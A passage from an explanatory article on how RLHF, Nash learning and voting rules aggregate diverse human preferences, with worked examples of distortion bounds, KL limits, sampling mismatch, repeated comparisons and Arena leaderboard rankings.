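Answer a has the highest average utility and beats the other two, winning 50.5% of comparisons with b and 57.5% with c, so a maximal lottery would always choose it. But c also beats b, winning 50.7% of their comparisons. Suppose 98% of the answers the developer samples are b, and a and c make up 1% each. Then almost every comparison involving a or c is against b, and c wins these slightly more often than a does. So c has the highest Borda score, and RLHF selects it even though it is the worst of the three answers,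 with about a third of the average utility of a. If all pairs appeared equally often, a would have the highest Borda score.

Ninety-eight different wordings of b would have the same effect as sampling b itself 98 times in 100. Alipour and Goyal use such copies to extend the lower bound to their own setting.

Gölz and colleagues apply the bounds to Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a single Bradley–Terry model to votes from the public. The "answers" here are language models, and average utility is how useful a model is to a random user with a random task. Another model on the list could be several times as useful on average as the top one. Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often, so the pairs are not independent draws and the upper bounds may not hold.

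### Copeland, plurality and random dictator

Copeland's rule, which counts majority victories, also has a distortion of at most 2F. If the Copeland winner w does not beat x* directly, then w at least ties some answer y that at least ties x*. The two inequalities from the Borda proof then hold with y in place of the random opponent. Under random errors, neither rule's upper bound depends on the number of answers, whereas both rules have unbounded distortion in classical models that assume error-free comparisons.

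Alipour and Goyal also show that for large β the distortion of Copeland's rule comes arbitrarily close to β, about twice that of maximal lotteries. This happens because Copeland's rule counts a victory with 50.1% of the vote the same as one with 90%. In their example, three answers beat one another in a cycle, and the tie-break selects the one with the lowest average utility.

Alipour and Goyal prove that every deterministic rule that uses win rates rounded to some fixed precision has a distortion of at least about 5β/8 for large β. They build a cycle of three answers in which the rounded margins are equal. A deterministic rule has to choose one answer, and the roles can always be arranged so that its choice is the worst one. A maximal lottery can spread its probability over all three, which is why it can reach β/2. Nobody yet knows the best possible distortion for deterministic rules in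 general.

Rules that use only first choices do much worse. Suppose there are 100 answers. Three per cent of users value answer w at 1 and the rest at 0, while the other 97% value w at 0 and all the rest at 1. With β = ln 99, users who favour w put it first only half the time, because there are 99 other answers they can choose by mistake. So w gets 1.5% of the first places from them. The majority's votes are split among the other 99 answers, which get about 1% each. Plurality therefore selects w, with an average utility of 0.03 instead of 0.97, a ratio of about 32. Alipour and Goyal prove that the distortion of plurality can reach roughly half of e^β or half of m, whichever is smaller.

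That reverses the classical result, in which plurality was the best deterministic rule and Borda and Copeland did very badly. Alipour and Goyal see the reversal as a reason to model errors, since few voting theorists ever recommended plurality.

The random dictator rule picks one annotator at random and uses that person's first choice. Its distortion grows in proportion to the number of answers. If everyone values one of 100 answers at 0.01 and the other 99 at 0, first choices are nearly random and the rule picks the good answer about once in 96 draws, so the distortion is about 96, although nobody loses more than 0.01.

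### Reading a worst-case ratio

The last example shows a weakness of distortion as a measure, which Alipour and Goyal acknowledge. Voters in the Bradley–Terry model respond to differences in utility, whereas distortion is a ratio. When all the utilities are close to zero, a tiny difference can produce a huge ratio, even though voters will barely react to that difference.

Ratios also depend on where zero is, and the zero of a VNM utility function is arbitrary. If we halve every utility in the 30/70 example at β = 4.6, add 0.5, and double β to 9.2, every user chooses exactly as before and a is still the better answer. But the averages are now 0.65 and 0.57, so the ratio falls from 2.14 to 1.14, while the guarantee F rises from 2.35 to 4.60. A distortion of 2 therefore means that users lose half the available benefit only if zero utility has a definite meaning, such as the value of a useless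 answer.

The upper end of the scale matters as much. Gölz and colleagues need no normalisation of the kind used in classical work, so a user who cares little may have utilities between 0 and 0.1. This has the advantage of preserving real differences in strength of feeling, but the scale must be wide enough for the user with the most at stake, and β depends on its width. If a typical user correctly judges the widest gap they ever face 99 times in 100, β is 4.6 only if nobody else faces a wider one. Suppose the stakes are ten times as high for a few users, and everyone makes errors at the same rate per unit of utility. The scale must then be ten times as wide, so β becomes 46 and F rises from 2.34 to 23. The figure of 2.34 therefore assumes that no minority cares far more than everyone else, although such a minority is what makes pooling risky.

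Even on a suitable scale, F does not measure the typical loss. For error-free rankings, Ebadian and colleagues note that real preferences often have a structure that rules out the worst cases. They also find that when there are few options, the exact bounds are much better than the general formulas suggest, and the rule with the best bound is sometimes different. For a given set of rankings, they can compute the lottery with the lowest worst-case ratio, which is more informative than a guarantee that covers every possible electorate. RLHF loses little or no average utility when users agree or when their utility gaps are all small.

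A method with a better worst case can still give a worse result in a particular case. In the earlier example with five people and three colours, red had an average utility of 0.7 and blue 0.6, although three of the five put blue first. At β = 4.6, blue beats both other colours by majority vote, so a maximal lottery selects blue. Red almost always beats green, so RLHF selects red, which is the better answer.

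## What changes when the trained model must stay close to its starting point?

Without a KL limit, only the answer with the highest reward matters, because RLHF puts all its probability there. Under a limit, that answer may be out of reach, and the result depends on how the reward model scores the answers that remain. Gölz and colleagues therefore compare a method with the best policy that satisfies the same limit:

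dist(f) = sup limsup (max AvgUtil(π) / AvgUtilₙ(f)), where the maximum is over policies π with D(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ τ.

The supremum is now taken over reference policies and limits as well as populations. Failing to give an excellent answer doesn't count against a method if the limit rules that answer out. The limit τ has to be fixed in advance, because if the benchmark depended on how far each method moved, a method that always returned the reference policy would be compared only with itself and score a perfect 1.

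### Rewards fitted from the wrong comparisons

Suppose a developer trains a small model on comparisons collected for a stronger one. The stronger model usually writes answer c, which most users love. The small model almost never writes c and splits its answers evenly between a and b. The population below adapts a construction by Gölz and colleagues, with β = ln 99, or about 4.6.

| Answer | Utility for 4% of users | Utility for 96% of users | Average utility | Share of sampled answers | Win rate against c | Fitted reward |
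|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.2 | 0.192 | 1% | 4.4% | −3.04 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0.040 | 1% | 4.9% | −3.00 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0.960 | 98% | – | 0 |

Answer c appears in 99.5% of the comparisons between different answers, and the reward model correctly ranks it first. The model's rewards for a and b depend almost entirely on how often each beats c. Answer b beats c slightly more often than a does, although a wins 69% of the comparisons between a and b.

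The reversal happens because the logistic curve is flat at its ends. Users in the majority value a at 0.2 more than b, so they pick a 71% of the time when they compare the two directly. Against c, both answers lose so heavily that the same 0.2 raises the majority's chance of picking them only from 1% for b to 2.5% for a. Users in the minority are indifferent between a and c but much prefer b to c, so they pick a over c 50% of the time and b over c 99% of the time. Their 49-point difference outweighs the majority's 1.5 points, even though the majority is 24 times as large.

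Without a KL limit, this mistake would be harmless, because RLHF and a utilitarian would both always choose c. Now set the limit at ln 2, or 0.69, and suppose the reference policy gives a and b half the time each and never gives c. No policy within the limit can give c, but a policy can always give a or always give b. RLHF always gives b, which lowers average utility from the reference policy's 0.116 to 0.04. The best permitted policy always gives a, for an average utility of 0.192, which is 4.8 times as much as under RLHF.

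A ratio of 4.8 is just above 4.69, the most that RLHF can lose at this β without a KL limit. The difference grows quickly with β. In the full proof, the minority's share is 10/(10 + e^β), the majority values a at 1/β, and many copies of c take the place of one oversampled answer. The average utility of a is then e^β/(10β) times that of b. At β = 10 this is about 220, whereas RLHF without a limit can lose at most a factor of 10. (At β = 4.6 the formula gives only 2.2, because the constants are chosen to make the proof easy. Shrinking the minority and the majority's liking for a together pushes the ratio towards 10.8.)

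### Comparing each answer with its predecessor

RLHF can do even worse if the two answers in a pair are not independent draws. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion then has no upper bound at any β.

Their proof uses a chain of answers and three equal groups of users, who all value the first answer at 1/3. Each new answer takes away all the utility of whichever group had the most, and gives slightly less than half of that amount to each of the other two groups. With β = ln 99, the chain begins like this:

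| Answer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average utility | Win rate against the previous answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | – |
| a₂ | 0 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.326 | 50.7% |
| a₃ | 0.218 | 0 | 0.707 | 0.308 | 51.9% |
| a₄ | 0.514 | 0.296 | 0 | 0.270 | 54.3% |
| a₅ | 0 | 0.523 | 0.227 | 0.250 | 52.2% |

Each answer beats the one before it, because two groups gain a little and the third group's large loss falls on the flat part of the curve, where the size of a loss hardly affects how often an answer wins. If nearly all comparisons are between neighbours in the chain, the fitted rewards rise with each answer, and RLHF selects the last one. Answer a₁ would beat a₅ in 58% of comparisons, but annotators hardly ever see that pair. Average utility falls towards zero as the chain gets longer, so the ratio grows without limit.

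This result comes from how answers are paired for comparison, not from the KL limit, which the proof makes loose enough to permit every policy. The upper bounds for RLHF without a limit don't apply, because they assume that each answer is compared with a representative mix of other answers. A developer who mainly compared each version of a model with the version before it would collect data that violates this assumption.

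### Nash learning under a KL limit

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) is a method for finding an equilibrium of the game that defines maximal lotteries, with both players restricted to policies within the KL limit. It does not fit a reward model.

As in the unrestricted game, the equilibrium policy π wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any rival policy within the limit, including π*, the permitted policy with the highest average utility. The linearisation lemma then gives AvgUtil(π*)/AvgUtil(π) ≤ F(β), by the same steps as for maximal lotteries. At β = 4.6, the trained model achieves at least 43% of the best average utility possible within the limit, whatever the reference policy and however tight the limit. No method can guarantee more from single comparisons, because the setting without a limit is a special case of this one.

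The proof makes no assumption about how the developer sampled the comparisons, because the game uses each pair's win rate, which does not depend on how often the pair appears. In the example with the stronger model, NLHF relies on the 69% win rate of a over b and always gives a, so it loses no welfare. The proof also makes little use of the KL divergence itself. Gölz and colleagues require only that the set of permitted policies be convex and include its boundary, so the same bound holds for other measures of distance that meet these conditions.

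Estimating win rates can take a lot of data. In the example, only about one in every 200 comparisons between different answers is between a and b. It takes around 30 comparisons of a with b to distinguish a 69% win rate from an even split, so the developer would need about 6,000 comparisons for this one prompt. A language model has countless possible answers, so developers have to estimate most win rates by generalising from similar pairs, a step the theorem doesn't cover.

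### From a limit to a penalty

In RLHF, a KL penalty of weight λ is interchangeable with a hard limit on distance from the reference policy. Suppose training with the penalty returns a policy at distance d. If another policy at distance d or less had a higher expected reward, it would also have a higher score after the penalty, and training would have returned it instead. So the returned policy is the best one under a hard limit of d. Gölz and colleagues also prove the converse, that every hard limit corresponds to some penalty.

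For NLHF, each player's payoff falls by λ times their own distance from the reference policy and rises by λ times their rival's. At equilibrium both play the same policy and the payoff is zero. If a policy no further from the reference won more than half of its comparisons against the equilibrium policy, a player could raise their payoff by switching to it, since their penalty would be no larger. The equilibrium policy therefore wins at least half of its comparisons against every such policy, and the bound F(β) follows as before.

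With a penalty, the guarantee is weaker in one respect. It compares the trained model only with policies within distance d of the starting point, and nobody knows d until training has finished. If the penalty is very heavy, the model barely moves, so it is compared only with policies that are also very close to the starting point. A good ratio is then weak evidence that the model serves users well.

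The strength of the penalty also determines how much damage a small error in the rewards can do. In the example, the rewards of a and b differ by only 0.034. If the reference policy never gives c, b becomes e^(0.034/λ) times as likely as a:

| Penalty weight λ | Probability of b | Average utility | Best average utility at the same distance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58% | 0.103 | 0.129 | 1.2 |
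| 0.01 | 97% | 0.045 | 0.187 | 4.2 |

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that seemingly minor aggregation errors in the reward model can become large when training optimises hard against it.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) attributes the neglect of minority preferences to the KL penalty itself. If 60% of annotators prefer x to y, the fitted reward gap is ln 1.5, or 0.41. Starting from an even split, a model trained with λ = 1 gives x 60% of the time, but one trained with λ = 0.1 gives x 98% of the time. The paper calls the extreme case "preference collapse" and proposes a different penalty, under which the model gives answers in proportion to people's preferences. This is a different goal from maximizing average utility, which a utilitarian would use to judge whether giving x 98% of the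 time is acceptable because x is better on average, or even 60% is too often because it isn't.

According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, developers of reasoning models often dropped this penalty when training with verifiable rewards. Regularisation is returning for models that use tools, but it now limits drift from the policy that generated the training samples rather than from a fixed reference model. Preference training still typically uses a reference model.

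### Mismatch as the cause of the exponential loss

Gölz and colleagues noted that their example of exponential loss requires a large difference between the reference policy and μ, the distribution that generates the answers for comparison. They left open what happens when the two are the same. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) answered this question for RLHF with clipped rewards in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They argue that the exponential loss results from the mismatch and is not a fundamental property of RLHF.

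They measure the mismatch by B, an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under μ to its probability under the reference policy. If μ produces an answer a million times as often as the reference policy does, B is at least ln 1,000,000, or 13.8. Their bounds cover several ranges of KL regularisation strength. In a range they call representative, they prove upper and lower bounds on the distortion that are both of order βB, apart from logarithmic factors. When μ equals the reference policy, the distortion is of order β, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

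Clipping replaces any reward outside a set range with the nearest end of the range. This matters under a KL penalty because training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that if all rewards lie between −R and R, the trained policy stays within a KL divergence of 2R/λ of the reference policy. Clipping can also remove spurious differences between low-ranked answers. If the developer in the example raised every reward below −3 to −3, a and b would tie and the model would keep its even split, with an average utility of 0.116 instead of 0.04. Clipping does not fully solve the problem, though, because the lower bound of order βB also applies to clipped rewards.

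The example depends on a mismatch between μ and the reference policy. Suppose the developer instead samples answers for comparison from the small model. Nearly all comparisons are then between a and b, so the reward model learns to score a above b, and RLHF gives a. Or suppose that both μ and the reference policy produce c 98% of the time. The trained model can then produce c while staying close to its starting point, so RLHF gives c to everyone. In both cases, RLHF chooses the same answer as a utilitarian.

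One part of the protection holds for every population, even without clipping. If μ equals the reference policy, an answer's Borda score is its win rate against a fresh answer from that policy, and these scores average one half. Halpern and colleagues point out that training raises the probability of an answer by a larger factor the higher its Borda score. The trained policy therefore wins at least half of its comparisons with the reference policy, and by the linearisation lemma

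AvgUtil(π_ref) ≤ F(β) · AvgUtil(π).

So training cannot reduce average utility by more than a factor of F, which is 2.34 at β = 4.6. In the example with a mismatch, training reduced average utility from 0.116 to 0.04, a factor of 2.9.

We cannot tell from this argument how the trained policy compares with the best permitted one. That comparison depends on the sizes of the reward gaps as well as their order, because the sizes determine how training changes the policy within the allowed distance from its starting point. Gölz and colleagues named this as a major technical difficulty in analysing RLHF.

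The table uses the same example, with the limit still at ln 2, and varies only how often the reference policy gives c. It shows how extreme a mismatch has to be before the loss becomes severe.

| Probability of c in the reference policy | RLHF's probabilities for a, b and c | Average utility under RLHF | Best average utility within the limit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41%, 43%, 17% | 0.253 | 0.270 | 1.07 |
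| 1 in a million | 44%, 50%, 7% | 0.169 | 0.205 | 1.2 |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 32%, 67%, 1% | 0.098 | 0.192 | 2.0 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 7%, 93%, 0.1% | 0.052 | 0.192 | 3.7 |
| 0 | 0%, 100%, 0% | 0.040 | 0.192 | 4.8 |

If the reference policy produces c one time in a million, RLHF makes good use of its permitted movement by using most of it to make c more likely. Users then lose less than a fifth of the available average utility because of the mistake about a and b. The mistake dominates only when c is so improbable that no feasible movement can make it likely.

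The proof by Gölz and colleagues requires an even less probable c, with probability below e^(−2/η) in the reference policy, where η is at most e^(−β). The logarithm of the density ratio therefore exceeds 2e^β, which is 198 at β = ln 99 and about 44,000 at β = 10. The formula βB allows an exponentially large distortion when B is exponentially large, so the two papers are consistent. In their lay summary, Oko and colleagues describe the loss as "relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme".

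NLHF still has the stronger guarantee. Its bound does not depend on B and has an exact constant, whereas a bound of "order β" could be several times larger. The formula βB can also be a poor estimate of the ratio in particular cases. When the reference policy produces c one time in a million, βB is 63, but the actual ratio is 1.2.

Matching frequencies is also not enough if the two answers in each pair are correlated. In the chain of answers, the developer samples every answer about equally often, apart from the two at the ends, and the reference policy is uniform. The sampling frequencies therefore nearly match the reference policy, yet the welfare loss of RLHF without clipping can be arbitrarily large. To benefit from matching, the developer must also draw the two answers in each pair independently.

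### How developers choose the answers to compare

The basic RLHF procedure satisfies both conditions, because developers draw both answers from the reference policy and then train that same model. Sometimes annotators rank a longer list of answers, which developers then split into pairs, as Halpern and colleagues describe. This doesn't change how often each pair appears, provided that every answer on the list is drawn independently.

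Developers depart from this procedure in several ways. NVIDIA uses public preference data for its reward models, and a collection such as Arena's votes contains answers from many models. Developers who reuse a public reward model, as in *Rufus-Air*, do not choose the compared answers. Filtering can also create a mismatch. If a model can phrase the same reply in a hundred ways and the developer merges them into one before sampling pairs, the reply appears far less often in comparisons than in the model's output.

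In the iterative deployment that Lambert and Calandra describe, developers retrain reward models on data from users of the deployed system. The new comparisons then come from a model close to the current one. This reduces the mismatch between the comparison data and the reference policy if the current model also serves as the next reference policy. The mismatch returns if developers keep an old reference policy or mix in old comparisons.

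Mismatch can also come from the prompts. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) separates a shift in which prompts people send from a shift in how the model answers them. Gölz and colleagues consider one prompt at a time, so their bounds cover only the shift in answers.

For whole answers, large values of B are more plausible than a probability of 10⁻³⁰ suggests. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its successive words or word fragments. If the model that wrote the compared answers gave each fragment a probability 1.2 times as high as the reference policy does, the log ratio for an answer of 500 fragments would be 500 × ln 1.2, or 91. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) reports measurements on real preference data that also suggest that B can be large. The difference between the log-probabilities that the reference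 model gave to the two answers in a pair had a standard deviation of 46.69, which corresponds to a factor of about 10²⁰. Much of that could reflect differences in length, and it compares two answers under one model, whereas B compares two distributions. Grouping answers by meaning would reduce B, because a model that never produces one exact text may often produce another with the same content.

The same measurements cast doubt on applying the bounds to DPO. Gölz and colleagues treat DPO and RLHF as equivalent, which holds when the policy can take any form and training finds the exact optimum. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* finds that for nearly half the pairs, the reference model's preference between the two answers leads DPO to optimise a fundamentally different objective from RLHF. DPO also performed worse when the researchers started it from a misaligned reference model.

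Real training may also stop well short of the worst case because the rewards differ so little. In the example, RLHF reaches the worst case only if it exploits a reward gap of 0.034 until b has almost all the probability. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model, however accurate, trains a policy poorly if it gives the policy's own answers similar rewards. An inaccurate reward model whose rewards vary as little should have just as little effect. Algorithms that divide rewards by their standard deviation within each prompt remove this protection because they enlarge even a gap of 0.034.

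On this evidence, a developer who collects fresh, independent pairs from the model being trained is close to the favourable case, in which the loss is of order β. Developers who reuse other models' comparisons can't assume this, though their loss is severe only if users also disagree in a particular way about the answers within reach. They can reduce the mismatch by giving more weight to comparisons between answers that the reference policy often produces. In the example, each comparison of a with b would need 2,500 times the weight implied by its frequency in the data, so the few available comparisons would have to be reliable. Sampling new pairs from the reference policy avoids that problem.

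## What extra data would recover average utility?

When each user makes one comparison and no record links answers to individuals, the data show only how often each answer beats each other answer. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, call these win rates the conditional preference distribution and treat it as what preference learning should aim for. Win rates do not determine how answers rank by average utility, so no method can beat the distortion bound F on such data, however many users take part. To do better, a developer has to collect a different kind of data or assume something about how tastes vary.

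### What an even split can mean

Suppose x wins exactly half of its comparisons with y. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe three populations that would produce this result:

- Everyone's choice is a coin flip, and the same person may answer differently next time.
- Half the annotators firmly prefer x and the other half firmly prefer y.
- Nobody would choose either answer, perhaps because the question is ambiguous, but the form has no "neither" button, so people pick at random.

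A developer might average out the noise in the first case, consider whose preferences to follow in the second, and rewrite the question in the third. But the developer cannot determine which case applies from anonymous forced choices.

Saravanan and colleagues make this exact with three quantities. The net preference μ is the share of choices for x minus the share for y. Persistent disagreement τ is the variance, across annotators, of each annotator's own net preference. The third quantity, α, is the share of responses that would be "neither" if the form allowed it. Anonymous choices determine μ, but they limit the other two only through

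α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

With an even split, μ is zero, so τ and α can take any values that add up to 1 or less.

Two changes to the annotation form would supply the missing data. A "neither" button measures α directly. Asking some annotators the same question twice makes it possible to calculate τ, which is twice the difference between the rate at which two different annotators disagree and the rate at which one annotator contradicts themselves. In the 30/70 population at β = 4.6, two random annotators disagree about a and b 50% of the time, but an annotator who answers twice gives different answers only 29% of the time, so τ is about 0.42. If everyone were nearly indifferent, both rates would be about 50% and τ would be about 0.

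Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on simulated data. They caution that τ can't separate differences in values from different readings of the instructions, since both produce equally persistent disagreement. τ also doesn't show which answer is better on average.

### Why two answers per person are not enough

At a β of about 4.46, the 30/70 population splits evenly between a and b, although a has the higher average utility. Now swap the two answers, so that 30% of users care a lot about b and 70% slightly prefer a. This mirror-image population also splits evenly, but here b is the better answer. Asking everyone twice doesn't separate the two populations. Asking three times does:

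| Comparisons per user | a wins all of them | b wins all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 35.2% | 35.2% |
| 3 | 30.7% | 25.0% |

In the mirror image the two columns change places, which makes no difference until the third row.

If a user picks a with probability p, that user picks it k times in a row with probability p^k. Asking each user d times therefore reveals only the population averages of p, p² and so on up to p^d. The average utility gap depends on the average of the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)), which no finite list of these averages can determine exactly.

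In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao work out how many repetitions are enough to rank language models correctly by average utility over users and tasks. A user compares the same two models on the same task d times, and the developer collects such sets from many user–task combinations. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, everyone has the same known β, and each repetition is a fresh random draw. Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between any two models.

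For every d, there are two populations that agree on the averages of p, p^2, ..., p^d but rank two models in opposite orders. The utility gap can be as large as a constant times tanh(β/4)^d/d. This shrinks geometrically as d grows, so a developer who wants to detect a gap of Δ needs at least on the order of log(1/Δ) repetitions, and there are methods that need no more than that order.

### Log-odds as a sum of winning streaks

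Their methods start from the series

ln(p/(1 − p)) = Σ (p^k − (1 − p)^k)/k, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

Each term compares the chance of k straight wins with the chance of k straight losses. With d comparisons per user, a developer can estimate the first d terms and drop the rest. In the 30/70 population at β = 4.6, dividing the truncated sum by β and averaging over users gives:

| Terms kept | Estimated utility gap between a and b |
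|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0015 |
| 2 | −0.0023 |
| 3 | 0.0014 |
| 5 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 0.045 |
| 50 | 0.124 |
| All | 0.160 |

Three comparisons per user put a ahead of b, although the estimated gap is still less than a hundredth of the true one.

There is a neat way to compute the truncated sum from the number of wins. Let H_n be the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, with H₀ = 0. If a model wins W of its d comparisons with a user, give it the score

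(H_W − H_(d−W))/β.

The expected value of this score is exactly the sum of the first d terms of the series, divided by β. With d = 2, two wins score 1.5/β, two losses score −1.5/β and a split scores zero. The expected score is therefore 1.5(p² − (1 − p)²)/β. This equals 1.5(2p − 1)/β, which is the sum of the first two terms divided by β. The harmonic score also stays finite when a model wins every time. Four wins out of four score 2.08/β, whereas the fitted log-odds would be infinite.

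The obvious alternative is to fit each user's utility gap by maximum likelihood, restrict it to the range from −1 to 1, and average the results. Aiyer and Shao prove that this needs at least on the order of 1/Δ² repetitions. Consider users whose true gap is 1, the top of the range, at β = 1. With 100 comparisons each, the unrestricted estimates would scatter around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.23. The restriction cuts every estimate above 1 down to 1 but leaves the low ones alone, so the average comes out near 0.91. More users would only make the 0.91 more precise. The bias shrinks with the square root of the number of repetitions, so halving it takes four times as many. (A third method keeps the restricted fit but replaces each result with a corrected value from a lookup table, which brings the requirement back down to a logarithm.)

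The constant multiplying the logarithm depends heavily on β. With each extra repetition, the bound on the error from dropping the later terms is multiplied by roughly σ(β). At β = 1 that factor is 0.73, so seven or eight more repetitions cut the bound tenfold. At β = 4.6 it is 0.99, and the same improvement takes about 230. The lower bound does not rule out a method that needs only about 11 repetitions at β = 4.6, because its factor is tanh(β/4), which is 0.82 there. This method needs many repetitions for people who rarely make mistakes, because a long run of wins looks much the same whether the utility gap is large or very large.

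### Stopping after a random number of comparisons

Most users don't have to answer all d times. Scoring 1 if a model wins all of its first k comparisons, and 0 otherwise, gives an unbiased estimate of p^k. So the developer can draw a random number K for each user, usually a small one, and collect only K comparisons. To make up for the users who stop early, the developer weights each term by the inverse of the probability of reaching it. If one user in four reaches the third comparison, the third term counts four times as much for those who do.

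Aiyer and Shao call this a Russian roulette estimator, after an older simulation technique. When K is capped at d, the estimator's expected value is the same truncated series as before. The cap still has to grow with log(1/Δ), but the average number of comparisons per user stays below a constant that doesn't depend on Δ.

Setting the cap requires some idea of Δ, which a developer may not have. A variant without a cap works for any Δ, but an occasional user has to answer a very large number of times. The average number of comparisons in this variant is constant in Δ but grows with β, since it must exceed 1 + e^β, which is 3.7 at β = 1 and about 100 at β = 4.6.

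### Tests on Arena data

Aiyer and Shao built test populations from 140,000 votes on Arena, the public leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena. They sorted the prompts into 30 clusters, fitted a separate Bradley–Terry model in each, and used the scores to give five language models different utilities in different clusters. They set the average utilities themselves, from 0.490 to 0.510 in steps of 0.005, and set β to 1. They then shifted weight between clusters to make the problem as hard as possible for the naive average, keeping each model's average utility fixed and changing each cluster's weight by at most a factor of five.

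With the real mix of prompts and unlimited users, the naive average ranked all five models correctly from one comparison per user and task. This held until the mix was at least 90% of the way to the hardest one. There, the naive average needed 96 repetitions, harmonic scores needed 4, and the roulette method needed an average of 1.84 with a cap of 4. The lookup table needed 16 for every mix.

The rates are clearer in a fully synthetic population. When Δ was reduced from 0.015 to 0.002, the number of repetitions required rose from 512 to 24,576 for the naive method and from 4 to 12 for harmonic scores. The roulette average rose from 1.84 to 2.24.

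These figures show when the expected scores fall in the right order, but not how many users it takes to see that order. In simulations with up to 32 repetitions on the hardest Arena mix, harmonic scores ranked correctly 99.95% of the time with a million user–task combinations, and the roulette method did so 64% of the time. With ten million, both almost always succeeded. The naive average never succeeded at either size. For comparison, Arena's January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes per user across all tasks.

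Independence between a user's repeated answers is also a strong assumption. Gölz and colleagues allow a user who sees the same pair twice to give perfectly correlated answers. People remember what they chose, or at least try to be consistent, and an answer repeated from memory adds no information about utility.

### What this means for leaderboards

Arena chooses pairs unevenly, which Gölz and colleagues worry could make its top model arbitrarily worse than another. Its fitting procedure removes much of this risk by dividing the weight of each vote by the probability of showing that pair, so that every pair counts equally (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, 2026). The bounds for Borda's rule then apply, so at any given β the top model's average utility can fall short of the best model's by no more than a fixed factor. A maximal lottery has a better guarantee,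 but it picks a model at random and doesn't produce a ranking.

Weighting every pair equally is still a choice, and its effect depends on which options are entered. A company that enters ten variants of one model, for example, changes the mix of opponents that every other model faces. To test how much such changes matter for real opinions, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, estimated utilities for political groups from 1,519 Pew survey questions and computed Borda rankings of the response options. Changing how often each option served as an opponent could alter the ranking for 306 questions and the winner for 136. In half of the 306 cases, shifting less than 23% of the probability between opponents was enough to alter the ranking.

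Arena's real mix of prompts caused no misranking in Aiyer and Shao's tests. This is only mildly reassuring, because the tests used five models, invented averages and a β at which pooling can do little harm.

A leaderboard also has purposes other than finding the model with the highest average utility. Haghtalab and colleagues describe two populations with identical win rates for six models, a to f. In one, 60% of users rank the models from a to f and 40% rank them from f to a. In the other, everyone's favourite is a, b or c. A Bradley–Terry fit puts a, b and c on top in both cases, although 40% of the first population like those three least. Haghtalab and colleagues want every top-k list to be locally stable, meaning that no more than 1/k of users prefer some excluded model to everything on the list. The top three are not locally stable in the first population, because 40% of users, more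 than a third, prefer f to all of them. Their method comes within a constant factor of local stability and needs roughly k comparisons per user, here between different models. It ignores how strongly users prefer one model to another, so it does not recover average utility.

### Linking two answers from one annotator

Asking people the same question repeatedly may not be practical. Shirali and colleagues consider what a developer could gain from knowing only that two answers, possibly to different questions, came from the same annotator.

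They start from the mistake in pooled training. Let r̄ be the average reward gap between two answers, with β included in the rewards, and let V be the variance of that gap across users. Pooled training treats the win rate as σ(r̄). A closer approximation is

win rate ≈ σ(r̄) + ½σ″(r̄)V,

where σ″ measures how the logistic curve bends. It is negative when r̄ is positive, so disagreement drags the better answer's win rate down. In the 30/70 population at β = 4.6, r̄ is 0.74 and V is 6.4. Without the variance term the formula predicts that a wins 68% of comparisons, and with it 43%. The true figure is 49.6%, so the correction overshoots but removes most of the error.

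Anonymous data cannot supply V, but if each annotator's answers are linked, the developer can train a second model to predict how often one annotator makes both of two given choices. When both choices are the same, the model's prediction estimates the average of p², from which the developer can calculate V. Nobody has to answer a question twice, so annotators' memory of earlier answers is not a problem, but the second model has to generalise well. In a small simulation with three types of user, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise with a lower average reward than the alternatives on either side. The corrected version moved towards the best policy, and did better still when the correction was stronger than is theoretically recommended.

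Even with better modelling, the correction is limited because linked pairs reveal at most the averages of p and p². Both averages are the same for the 30/70 population at β = 4.46 and its mirror image, so linked pairs cannot distinguish the two.

Shirali and colleagues also consider a much richer dataset, in which one annotator from every type of user judges each pair and all the types are equally common. They keep only the pairs on which the whole panel agrees. If r_u is type u's reward gap between a and b, then

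P(all choose a)/P(all choose b) = e^(sum of r_u),

because the odds of independent choices multiply. The log-odds of a unanimous verdict are therefore the number of types times the average reward gap, which is what a utilitarian wants to know.

This method discards almost all the data. A panel of ten can represent the 30/70 population, with three members from the minority and seven from the majority. At β = 4.6, a unanimous panel is about 1,570 times as likely to choose a as b, but only about one panel in 6,700 is unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss function that trains the policy directly and converges on the right answer must ignore split panels. If there is enough data on each type, a developer can avoid this waste by fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging them.

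They tried the unanimous method on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length conversations. Agreement with the true average rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for the reward model and from 67.4% to 71.7% for a model trained with DPO. The researchers redrew the simulated labels for each pair until all three types agreed, so these results don't account for the labels that would be discarded when a panel disagreed.

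### The sign estimator

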